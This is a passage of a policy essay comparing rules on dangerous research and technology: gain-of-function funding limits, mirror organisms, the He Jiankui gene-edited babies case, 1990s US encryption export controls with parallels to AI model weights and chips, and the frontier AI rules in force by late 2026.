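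NIH's concern about tuberculosis research has some merit. The disease kills more than a million people a year, and strains that resist the main drugs are already a serious problem, so making a more resistant strain in a laboratory is not obviously harmless. I find it much harder to see what danger a study of antibodies could pose. NIH also chose the 40 projects under the wording of the 2025 order, which did not have the new policy's two categories. Some of them may restart once the review body can examine them, and its decisions will be an early sign of how strictly officials intend to apply the policy.

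### Definitions that are too broad or too narrow

The same difficulty has come up under every version of the American rules since 2014:

| Rule | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | no new federal funding |
| 2017 framework | work expected to create or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | review by HHS |
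| 2024 policy | certain work with listed agents, plus work likely to create a pandemic pathogen from any starting point | review, stricter for possible pandemic pathogens |
| 2026 policy | work with any biological agent that risks one of seven outcomes and serious harm to society | funding ban, with review of borderline cases |

A narrow definition is easy to apply, but some dangerous work falls outside it. The 2014 pause named three groups of viruses, so an experiment that made some other virus more contagious could go ahead. The select agent list similarly omits new dangers until officials add them. In November 2021, nearly two years into the pandemic, HHS added certain hybrids of the first SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. Researchers may also redesign or redescribe a project to fall just outside a narrow rule.

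A broad definition covers more of the dangerous research, but also a lot of harmless research. GAO's auditors defined the research they were studying as anything that changes a microbe's traits in a way that could increase the risk of human illness or death, so they included experiments on self-spreading vaccines meant to protect African wildlife from Ebola. A reviewer might well want to examine such a project, but a ban could stop work that would prevent outbreaks.

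Suppose that ten of 1,000 proposals are dangerous, and that a narrow definition covers five proposals, three of them dangerous, while a broad one covers 200, nine of them dangerous. The broad definition catches six more dangerous projects but also covers 189 more harmless ones, about 32 for each additional dangerous project. If each of those harmless projects faces a 90-day review, the delay may be worth it to avoid a possible pandemic, but if each is banned, the country loses 189 useful studies.

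A sensible rule can therefore use a broad definition to decide what gets reviewed and a narrower one to decide what is banned. The NIH Guidelines of 1976 similarly sorted experiments into levels of containment and forbade only a few. The July 2026 policy also has two tiers, which is its best feature, but the boundary between them is unclear. Much will depend on whether the review body publishes clear reasons for its decisions. It must report on its recommendations every year, which HHS never did in detail for the 2017 framework, so researchers may gradually learn where the boundary is.

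Since June 2025, though, American researchers have worked under a broad definition of dangerous pathogen research, with no review process. Projects that would need only closer review under the new policy have been treated the same as projects that nobody should fund.

### Mirror organisms

Most limits on pathogen research followed an experiment or an accident, but the July 2026 policy also bans funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which nobody can yet make. A footnote includes their creation in the first outcome (making an agent more harmful).

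Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth uses mainly one form of each. Its proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, for example, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in Science that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. They thought building one would take at least a decade and recommended that nobody try without strong evidence that it would be safe.

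No government had passed a law against such research when the policy came out, according to 虎嗅网, and some scientists considered a ban premature. Their worry is reasonable because individual mirror molecules could become useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly. But chemists can make small mirror molecules without making a mirror organism, and the footnote mentions only organisms.

An early ban requires fewer sacrifices than a late one. Few scientists have built careers on mirror organisms, no company sells a product that depends on them, and no patient is waiting for a treatment that only a mirror bacterium could provide. All of that might change in 20 years. The argument over bird flu research began only after the ferret experiments, when the teams already had results to publish and colleagues to defend them.

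Nobody will break the ban on mirror organisms for years to come, but this will prove little about the rule. The same was true of Britain's 14-day limit on embryos when no one could grow an embryo that long. The harder cases will probably come from research that leads toward a mirror organism. A laboratory might want to build a mirror version of the machinery cells use to make proteins, which would help chemists produce drugs but also bring a mirror cell closer. The footnote gives no guidance on whether the government may pay for that work.

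## Rules against creating gene-edited babies

Many countries had rules against gene-edited babies before anyone could make one. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had gene-edited. His work broke China's rules. A third child was born from it in 2019.

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo that will start a pregnancy. The change can reach every cell in the child's body, including the cells that make eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. Ordinary gene therapy alters other cells, such as those of the liver, and its effects end with the patient. Dr He used CRISPR, a tool that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts it. The gene changes when the cell repairs the cut. CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place (an off-target edit). It can also change some of an embryo's cells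 and miss others, so the child has a mixture of edited and unedited cells (mosaicism).

### The rules in 2018

Liu (2020), in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, cites a survey of 39 countries. Twenty-five banned heritable editing by law, and four, including China, banned it through guidelines. The position in nine was ambiguous, and the survey classed only the United States as "restrictive". Offenders faced up to ten years in prison in Britain and up to 20 in France.

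China's ban was a response to an earlier experiment. In 2003 a team that included the fertility doctor John Zhang reported a pregnancy in China from embryos made by moving the nuclear DNA of one fertilised egg into another. None of the three fetuses survived. The health ministry quickly issued guidelines against the technique and against gene editing to treat infertility, according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*. The ministry had some power over licensed fertility clinics, but no statute made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

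The United States had no such statute either. Since 2015, Congress has used a rider of about 100 words in the FDA's yearly funding bill to forbid the agency from considering any trial that involves a heritable change to an embryo. A trial without the FDA's permission is illegal, so the rider works as a ban for as long as Congress renews it. Lawmakers considered dropping it in 2019, as Darnovsky (2019) warned in *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*. A separate provision denies federal money to research on embryos. Neither provision stops a private laboratory from editing embryos that it will never implant.

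Scientists had also set their own standard. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was broad agreement in society. Dr He made much the same point about safety shortly before his experiment began.

### The experiment and the consent form

Dr He assembled a secret team in June 2016, according to a provincial investigation quoted in *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021). Over the next two years the team recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. It aimed to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. Some people are born with a 32-letter deletion in this gene and resist most strains of the virus.

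The project got past two checks through fraud. Dr He claimed that a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee had approved the study in March 2017. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* reports that the hospital denied reviewing it and said someone had forged the signatures. Chinese rules also barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team sent healthy people to take the blood tests in their place. Many of the clinic's staff probably did not know what they were helping with.

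The parents received a 23-page consent form in very technical language, which *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* describes as inappropriate. The form called the project AIDS vaccine research. According to Chen and colleagues, it mentioned that the editing might miss its target but did not explain what that could mean for a child. The team washed the fathers' sperm before fertilisation but did not tell the couples that this step alone prevents a father from passing on HIV. The editing therefore gave the babies no extra protection at birth. At best, it might have made them harder to infect later in life.

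Couples had strong reasons to sign. The project offered fertility treatment, care and allowances worth about $40,000, according to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*, and no Chinese clinic could lawfully treat them. The consent form required couples who withdrew after an embryo transfer to repay the project's costs. The form failed to meet American consent rules on explaining risks, disclosing alternatives and letting participants leave without penalty.

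The editing itself went badly. Neither twin had the 32-letter deletion. Instead, they have alterations to CCR5 that nobody had studied in people. Dr He's own data also showed an off-target change.

### The colleagues who knew

Dr He had told several scientists, mostly outside China, what he was doing. Some encouraged him and others objected, but none alerted the public. Chen and colleagues think that earlier disclosure could have prevented at least one of the two pregnancies.

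Scientists who knew of Dr He's plan had reasons to keep quiet. They usually treat letters about unpublished work as confidential, and someone who reports a colleague may lose collaborators. A biologist in California who was worried about an experiment in Shenzhen also had no obvious authority to call. But objecting privately did not stop Dr He, and the people who might normally have caught him never saw the plan because the approval was forged. Chen and colleagues favour an international body that would take scientists' reports of such cases.

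Dr He entered the study in a public trial register only on 8 November 2018, around the time the twins were born. MIT Technology Review found the trial documents and published a story on 25 November, and he released videos about the births the same day. The website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article celebrating a historic breakthrough, then deleted it as condemnation spread. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement against the experiment. Days later, at a summit in Hong Kong, Dr He disclosed the second pregnancy.

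### The sentence and the new crime

On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced Dr He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that he and two colleagues pleaded guilty to practising medicine illegally. One colleague got two years in prison and the other a suspended sentence. The court held a closed hearing, citing the families' privacy. It found that the men knew they were breaking state rules and had not verified that the method was safe, according to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). Dr He was free by April 2022.

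The charge rested on the men's lack of medical licences, so a licensed doctor who did the same thing might have escaped it. China closed that gap in December 2020 by adding a specific offence to its criminal law. Since March 2021, anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal can go to prison for up to three years in a serious case and seven in an especially serious one. The government also set up a national committee on the ethics of science and drafted rules that would send high-risk work to national review.

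Chen and colleagues doubt that such reforms changed the conditions that had encouraged Dr He. The state had given him money and a place in its top talent programme, and state television had profiled him as an inventor who could beat the West. He may well have expected praise for the twins, and he received it for a few hours. If so, the guideline had barely deterred him, because it stated no punishment and seemed unimportant compared with the rewards for a world first. After his conviction, other scientists had reason to expect punishment if they did the same.

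### No further reported births

No other birth of a gene-edited child was publicly known by early December 2026. Dr He claimed in a January 2026 interview that all three children are healthy, but no independent body has assessed them, according to 虎嗅网.

This record is only partly reassuring. The world learned of the first births because Dr He wanted credit for them, and a clinic that wanted only its fee could keep such a birth secret. Safety problems also gave scientists a good reason to hold back, regardless of the law. In an experiment published in 2020, Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos with a gene for inherited blindness. About half of the repairs failed, and some embryos lost large parts of a chromosome or the whole chromosome.

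Still, the rule probably helped, because people had the means to break it. CRISPR is cheap, and many fertility clinics have the other skills needed. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos for deaf couples, but said he would seek official approval first. Russia's health ministry called such work premature, and nobody has reported a birth from his project. He is one example of a capable scientist who wanted to go ahead but apparently stopped because he lacked permission.

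Rules against human reproductive cloning, which means creating a child with the same nuclear DNA as an existing person, have an even better record. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and in 2018 a Shanghai team reported cloning two monkeys in a similar way. Many countries ban the procedure in people, though the United States has no federal statute against it. Several groups have claimed to have cloned a baby, but none has offered proof. A rule can last for decades with little enforcement if almost nobody wants to break it, and few people want to have a child by cloning, which often fails and produces many abnormal pregnancies.

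### Start-ups and permissive countries

Since 2025, funded companies have put pressure on the rule against editing babies. Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur who was once married to Dr He, told NPR (2025) that her company, then called Manhattan Project, wanted to do this work "in the light, with transparency". It closed in March 2026, and Tie founded Origin Genomics, which says it will only do research, in the United States and under an independent ethics board. In September it was testing its technology on cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy*). A rival, Preventive, has raised $30 million. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive (Fortune, 2025).

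Preventive has looked at working in the United Arab Emirates. A Wall Street Journal reporter told KQED that embryo editing is legal there. Business Standard (2025) reports that the company has promised not to begin human trials until it has established safety. Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, has considered testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules on trials. The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal ban.

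Fertility experiments are easy to move abroad because they need only a clinic and a few skilled people, and embryos and patients can travel. In 2016 Zhang announced the birth of a boy whose embryo combined DNA from three people. His team had made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. In 2017, when the boy was more than a year old, the FDA cited the rider and told Zhang that he could not lawfully offer the procedure in the United States.

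A company that moves abroad still depends on the country it left. Its investors and customers may live there, and it may need patented tools. The Broad Institute, which licenses newer and more precise versions of CRISPR, told Undark for *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) that its written licences prohibit editing the human germline (eggs, sperm and embryos). A government can also punish its own citizens for what they do overseas. The American rider doesn't do this, because it binds only the FDA.

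In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes stronger national bans and would deny funding, academic credit and equipment to researchers who ignore them. The call has no legal force. The organisations also have an interest in a moratorium, since some of their members sell treatments for diseases that embryo editing might prevent, and a scandal over edited babies could hurt them too.

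Tie takes the opposite view. The headline of a profile by Kleeman (2026) quotes her as saying "There is no way to stop this". Her own company is a poor example of the defeatist objection, because her plan to offer a related treatment for mitochondrial disease depends on legislators authorising it. In June, the House of Representatives passed an FDA spending bill for 2027 that kept the rider (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*).

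### Is the ban too strict?

The best medical case for editing concerns couples who can't have a healthy child of their own any other way. Most couples at risk can have several embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. If the parents each carry one faulty copy of a gene and a child needs two faulty copies to have the disease, each embryo has a one in four chance of having it, and the chance that three embryos are all affected is 1 in 64. But if both parents have the disease, every embryo will have it, so screening can't help them.

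Such couples are rare. According to Undark, a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders found that fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit from editing. The need may be greater in sub-Saharan Africa, where there may be thousands of couples who would be certain to pass on sickle cell disease. Lucas Harrington, who founded Preventive, has estimated that editing an embryo could cost a few thousand dollars, while gene therapy for one patient often costs millions. A ten-year wait would leave some children with a painful illness that editing might have prevented.

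Nobody can yet tell whether an edited embryo is safe. In June 2026 Egli's team reported using base editing, which changes DNA without cutting both strands, on two genes in human embryos. The method avoided the heavy damage of the 2020 experiment, but some embryos were still mosaic, meaning their cells differed genetically, and Egli said it was not ready for the clinic. Testing can't reliably detect mosaicism because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo. If a tenth of the cells carry a harmful error and the clinic tests five at random, the chance that all five look normal is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A child born from that embryo could live with the error and perhaps pass it on.

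Some people are also drawn to embryo editing as a way to enhance children. Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that preventing disease offered no real benefit and that most people in the room wanted "a smarter baby". Intelligence depends on so many genes that editing embryos to raise it may never work well. If it did, millions of parents might want it, and others might feel obliged to follow. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) includes inequality and eugenics among its reasons for waiting at least ten years.

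I think there is a strong safety case for banning pregnancies from edited embryos for now. But the American ban is cruder than it needs to be, because it bars the FDA from considering an application, however good the evidence. Britain's Parliament, by contrast, legalised the three-person technique for serious mitochondrial disease in 2015. The fertility regulator approves each case, and doctors reported the first eight babies from the programme in 2025. Under a similar system for embryo editing, the regulator could refuse every application at first but tell companies what evidence would change its decision, which would give them less reason to look abroad.

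## US export controls on encryption

For decades the US government regulated encryption software, which can easily cross borders, under the law on arms exports. By 2000 it had dropped most of these controls. Of the seven cases, this one best supports the defeatist objection, because the controls covered knowledge and software, and both spread anyway.

### Why the law treated encryption as a weapon

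Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and an eavesdropper with no better method must try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many, far more than all the world's computers could try.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and decodes foreign communications, and strong encryption abroad threatened that work. A State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), warned that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could use it to hide their messages. Cryptography was therefore on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles. The controls applied only to exports, so Americans could make, sell and use encryption of any strength at home.

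By the late 1990s, the rules defined "export" broadly enough to include putting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach. Anyone doing so needed a licence first, and officials could refuse one if they thought the export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they had referred a case to the president, and no court could review the final decision. The rules exempted code printed on paper but covered the same code on a floppy disk. Other software could escape control if foreign suppliers already offered it, but encryption software could not.

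Companies could get export approval faster by weakening their products' encryption. From 1992 the government readily approved mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, so Netscape offered one browser with 128-bit encryption for Americans and another with 40-bit encryption for everyone else.

### From a published paper to free software

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages had to share a secret key beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a method that removed this requirement, called public-key cryptography. Each person has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to them and a private key that decrypts it, so strangers can communicate securely.

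Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical version, RSA, the next year. Scientific American described it, and the researchers offered to post their report to any reader who sent a stamped envelope. An NSA employee wrote to an engineering society that publishing such work might break the export law. MIT delayed the mailing but later sent the reports. In 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers advised that requiring scientists to get a licence before publishing ideas about cryptography was unconstitutional.

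Secrecy would probably not have worked for long anyway. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency had discovered public-key cryptography a few years earlier and told nobody outside government, but the Americans discovered it independently.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's code as a book, which anyone could lawfully send abroad. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

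### The Clipper chip and the companies

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of a key to every chip. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Civil liberties groups objected to the surveillance, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the American government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could trick the chip into encrypting a call without giving the police a usable record of the key. The administration dropped the plan within a few years.

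The growth of online shopping made weak encryption a commercial problem. In 1995 a researcher in France took eight days to find the key to a message encrypted by Netscape's export version, using spare computing time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals who could offer stronger encryption. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

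In late 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the State Department's arms rules to the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. A 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to find as a 40-bit one, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

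### What the courts decided

After the 1996 change, scientists still needed a licence to post encryption code online. Daniel Bernstein was already fighting that requirement in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, a program that built an encryption system out of a one-way hash function, a procedure that condenses data and can't in practice be reversed. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show that this distinction was absurd. Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything until the user added a hash function. The State Department still told him he needed a licence to publish it, and at first said the same of his academic paper.

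Courts almost never reviewed licensing decisions, as FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains, so Daniel Bernstein, who challenged the rules, had to argue that they violated the Constitution. In 1996 a federal trial judge, Marilyn Patel, held that source code, the text that programmers write and read, counts as speech under the First Amendment. She then struck down the State Department's licensing rules. In 1997 she also struck down the Commerce Department's rules, but suspended that order while the government appealed.

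In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak. The majority found that the export rules applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked safeguards such as firm deadlines and court review. It called its holding narrow. It did not decide that all software is speech, and it took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. A direct and immediate danger to the country might have justified a restraint, but the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle posed one.

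The dissenting judge thought most people wanted encryption code in order to use it, and that exporting it was more like supplying a tool than making a speech. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to his own academic work.

In September 1999, less than five months after the panel's opinion, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government then loosened the rules, and the court sent the case back without a new ruling. In 2003 Patel held that Bernstein had no standing to challenge the loosened rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

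Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook, but would need a licence for an electronic copy containing the programs. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The court did not decide whether the export rules were valid, and told the trial court to consider the newly amended rules. It added that national security can outweigh free speech if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would directly reduce it.

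So no appeals court ruling now in force holds that licensing encryption exports was unconstitutional. *Junger* still binds federal trial courts in four states, but it requires them only to review restrictions on source code under the First Amendment. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

The most recent appeals ruling gives code less protection than *Junger* did. The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) concerned files for 3D-printing guns. The court called *Bernstein*, which has no legal force, "illuminating," but held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code" that nobody uses to express anything. Judges must look at what the code does, who is sharing it and why. In August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling,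 according to the docket of *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

### The rules of January 2000

The rules that made Bernstein's appeal moot let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single government review. They also let anyone post open-source encryption code online after notifying the government. Some controls remained, including limits on sales to embargoed countries.

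Commercial pressure was probably the main reason for the timing of the change, though it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed. The White House announced the change in September 1999, four months after Bernstein won and before the court withdrew its decision. But by then more than half of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill that would have removed most of the controls, and software companies had lobbied for years. A court victory about source code would also have done little for companies selling finished programs, which customers receive as object code.

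### Delay and weaker products

For most of the 1990s, the controls meant that people outside the United States who used American software usually got weak encryption, because few of them looked for alternatives. To comply, the export edition of IBM's Lotus Notes used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of those bits in a form that only the agency could read. The NSA had to find only the other 40 bits, which made breaking a key about 17 million times easier for it than for anyone else.

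How much intelligence this produced is still secret. The controls may have delayed the general use of strong encryption abroad by several years. They were much less effective at keeping it from careful spies and terrorists, who had more reason than most people to download PGP.

The weakness also remained after the rules ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the short keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them, which exposed Americans as well as people in other countries.

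### Why the controls failed

Five causes worked together, but they undermined different parts of the system. Free copying made the controls on individuals ineffective. Once PGP was on foreign computers, prosecuting Zimmermann could not have removed it. Commercial pressure, rather than copying, helps explain why the government relaxed the rules for companies. American firms mostly obeyed the rules and sold weaker products for years, but they lost more business with each year they complied, because customers wanted strong encryption and foreign suppliers could provide it.

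The law mattered most to researchers. The First Amendment made it risky for the government to censor papers and books on encryption, so the ideas stayed public, and a competent programmer could turn them into software.

Many experts also thought the spread of encryption was good. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Banks needed encryption to protect payments, and the Ninth Circuit panel suggested it could restore some of the privacy people had lost to electronic communication. Such views made the controls harder to defend politically. Scientists often help restrict a technique they believe might start an epidemic, as they did in 1974, but most cryptographers were trying to get rid of the export controls.

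The failure is also weak evidence about how a stricter law would have done. The US government was trying to keep a product from foreigners while letting anyone in America buy it, which is nearly the hardest kind of restriction to enforce. A ban on domestic use might have slowed the spread more, while doing far more harm to privacy and commerce.

### Algorithms, weights and data centres

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them, and enough computing power, can run the model. The causes that defeated the encryption controls apply very unevenly to AI:

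| Cause | AI algorithms | Published weights | Large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying costs almost nothing | yes | yes, though running a large model is expensive | no, each run needs many chips and a lot of power |
| Foreign suppliers exist | yes | yes | yes, but they need advanced chips |
| Buyers want the product | yes | yes | yes |
| The law protects speech | strongly for papers, less certainly for code | unsettled | probably not |
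| Experts think it beneficial | mostly | divided | divided |

Of the parts of AI that rules might cover, algorithms are the most like encryption. A better training method may fit in a short paper, and a researcher who changes jobs can remember it. A rule against publishing such a method would face the same constitutional objections as the encryption rules, and someone abroad might discover the method independently, as happened with public-key cryptography.

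Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that published weights resemble PGP in that the developer cannot recall them. Foreign supply is just as much of a problem, since Chinese companies release strong models such as Kimi K3 (July 2026). Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should abandon export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs. American companies have also campaigned against restrictions, as they did in the 1990s. Tech Policy Press agrees with the companies that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of these models should still have to reduce the risks.

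The legal parallel is weaker. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but even an expert cannot read meaning from the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. EFF, which backed Bernstein's lawsuit, replies that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns as restricting encryption did. The Third Circuit's approach favours Rozenshtein, but no court has settled the question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building speech protections into any licensing system for weights, whichever side is right. Deadlines and court review, which the encryption rules lacked, would be obvious protections to start with.

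A company that keeps its weights private can still withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June after the company made security commitments. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order had a doubtful legal basis because users receive a model's answers, not its weights. The order also cut off Americans whom the government had not meant to affect. But it took effect at once, whereas no order could have withdrawn PGP after 1991.

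Training a frontier AI model is harder to hide or copy than encryption software, because it requires many advanced chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Governments can count chips and license their sale, but a developer who cannot buy chips can rent them in another country. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

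Better algorithms could weaken chip controls further by letting developers do more with less hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released highly competitive models even though the controls limited China's supply of computing power. Training also produces a file of weights, and if someone steals or publishes that file, limits on the data centre can no longer contain the model. The government would then face the same problem it had with PGP.

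## Rules for developing the most capable AI models

Large training runs are hard to hide, and lawmakers have made legal duties depend on how much computing a run uses. A developer can estimate that amount from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Lawmakers use computing as a rough substitute for the model's capabilities, which are their main concern but can't be measured until the model exists.

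### The binding rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act sets two thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetical operations to train. Its developer must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk to the European market or to public safety. Its developer must also test the model by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, guard the weights against theft and report serious incidents. Foreign companies have the same duties if they offer the model in Europe.

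The EU AI Act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline, while a voluntary code of practice does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused to.

The Commission gained the power to impose fines under these rules on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies. In September, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen,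 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission appears not to have fined a developer or recalled a model by early December.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the higher European threshold, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. A company that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, so each company largely writes the rules that the state can enforce against it. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, and no public penalty seems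 to have followed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law. It gives developers less time to report incidents than California's law does, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
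|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties begin | above 10²⁵ operations | above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | as in California |
| Incident deadline | no fixed number of days; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
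| Enforcement so far | requests for information | no known penalty | not yet in force |

The maximum penalty is much larger in Europe than in California. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports a maximum fine of 3% of revenue, so a company with $30 billion in revenue could owe $900 million. California's maximum is $1 million, or about 18 minutes of the same company's revenue.

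No federal statute covers the development of frontier models. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or a judge can override a state law. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senate negotiators also want an override, along with a duty of care for developers and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress appears to have passed none of these by early December 2026. If Congress overrode state laws without imposing strong duties of its own, American developers would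 have fewer obligations than they have now.

### One training run against the thresholds

Suppose a company with $1 billion in revenue plans to train a language model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Training the model would take 100 days on about 14,500 of these chips and cost roughly $70 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour.

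| Threshold | The run compared with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³, EU general-purpose model | 500 times as large | basic duties apply |
| 10²⁵, EU systemic risk | 5 times as large | strictest duties apply |
| 10²⁶, California | half as large | no duties for this model |
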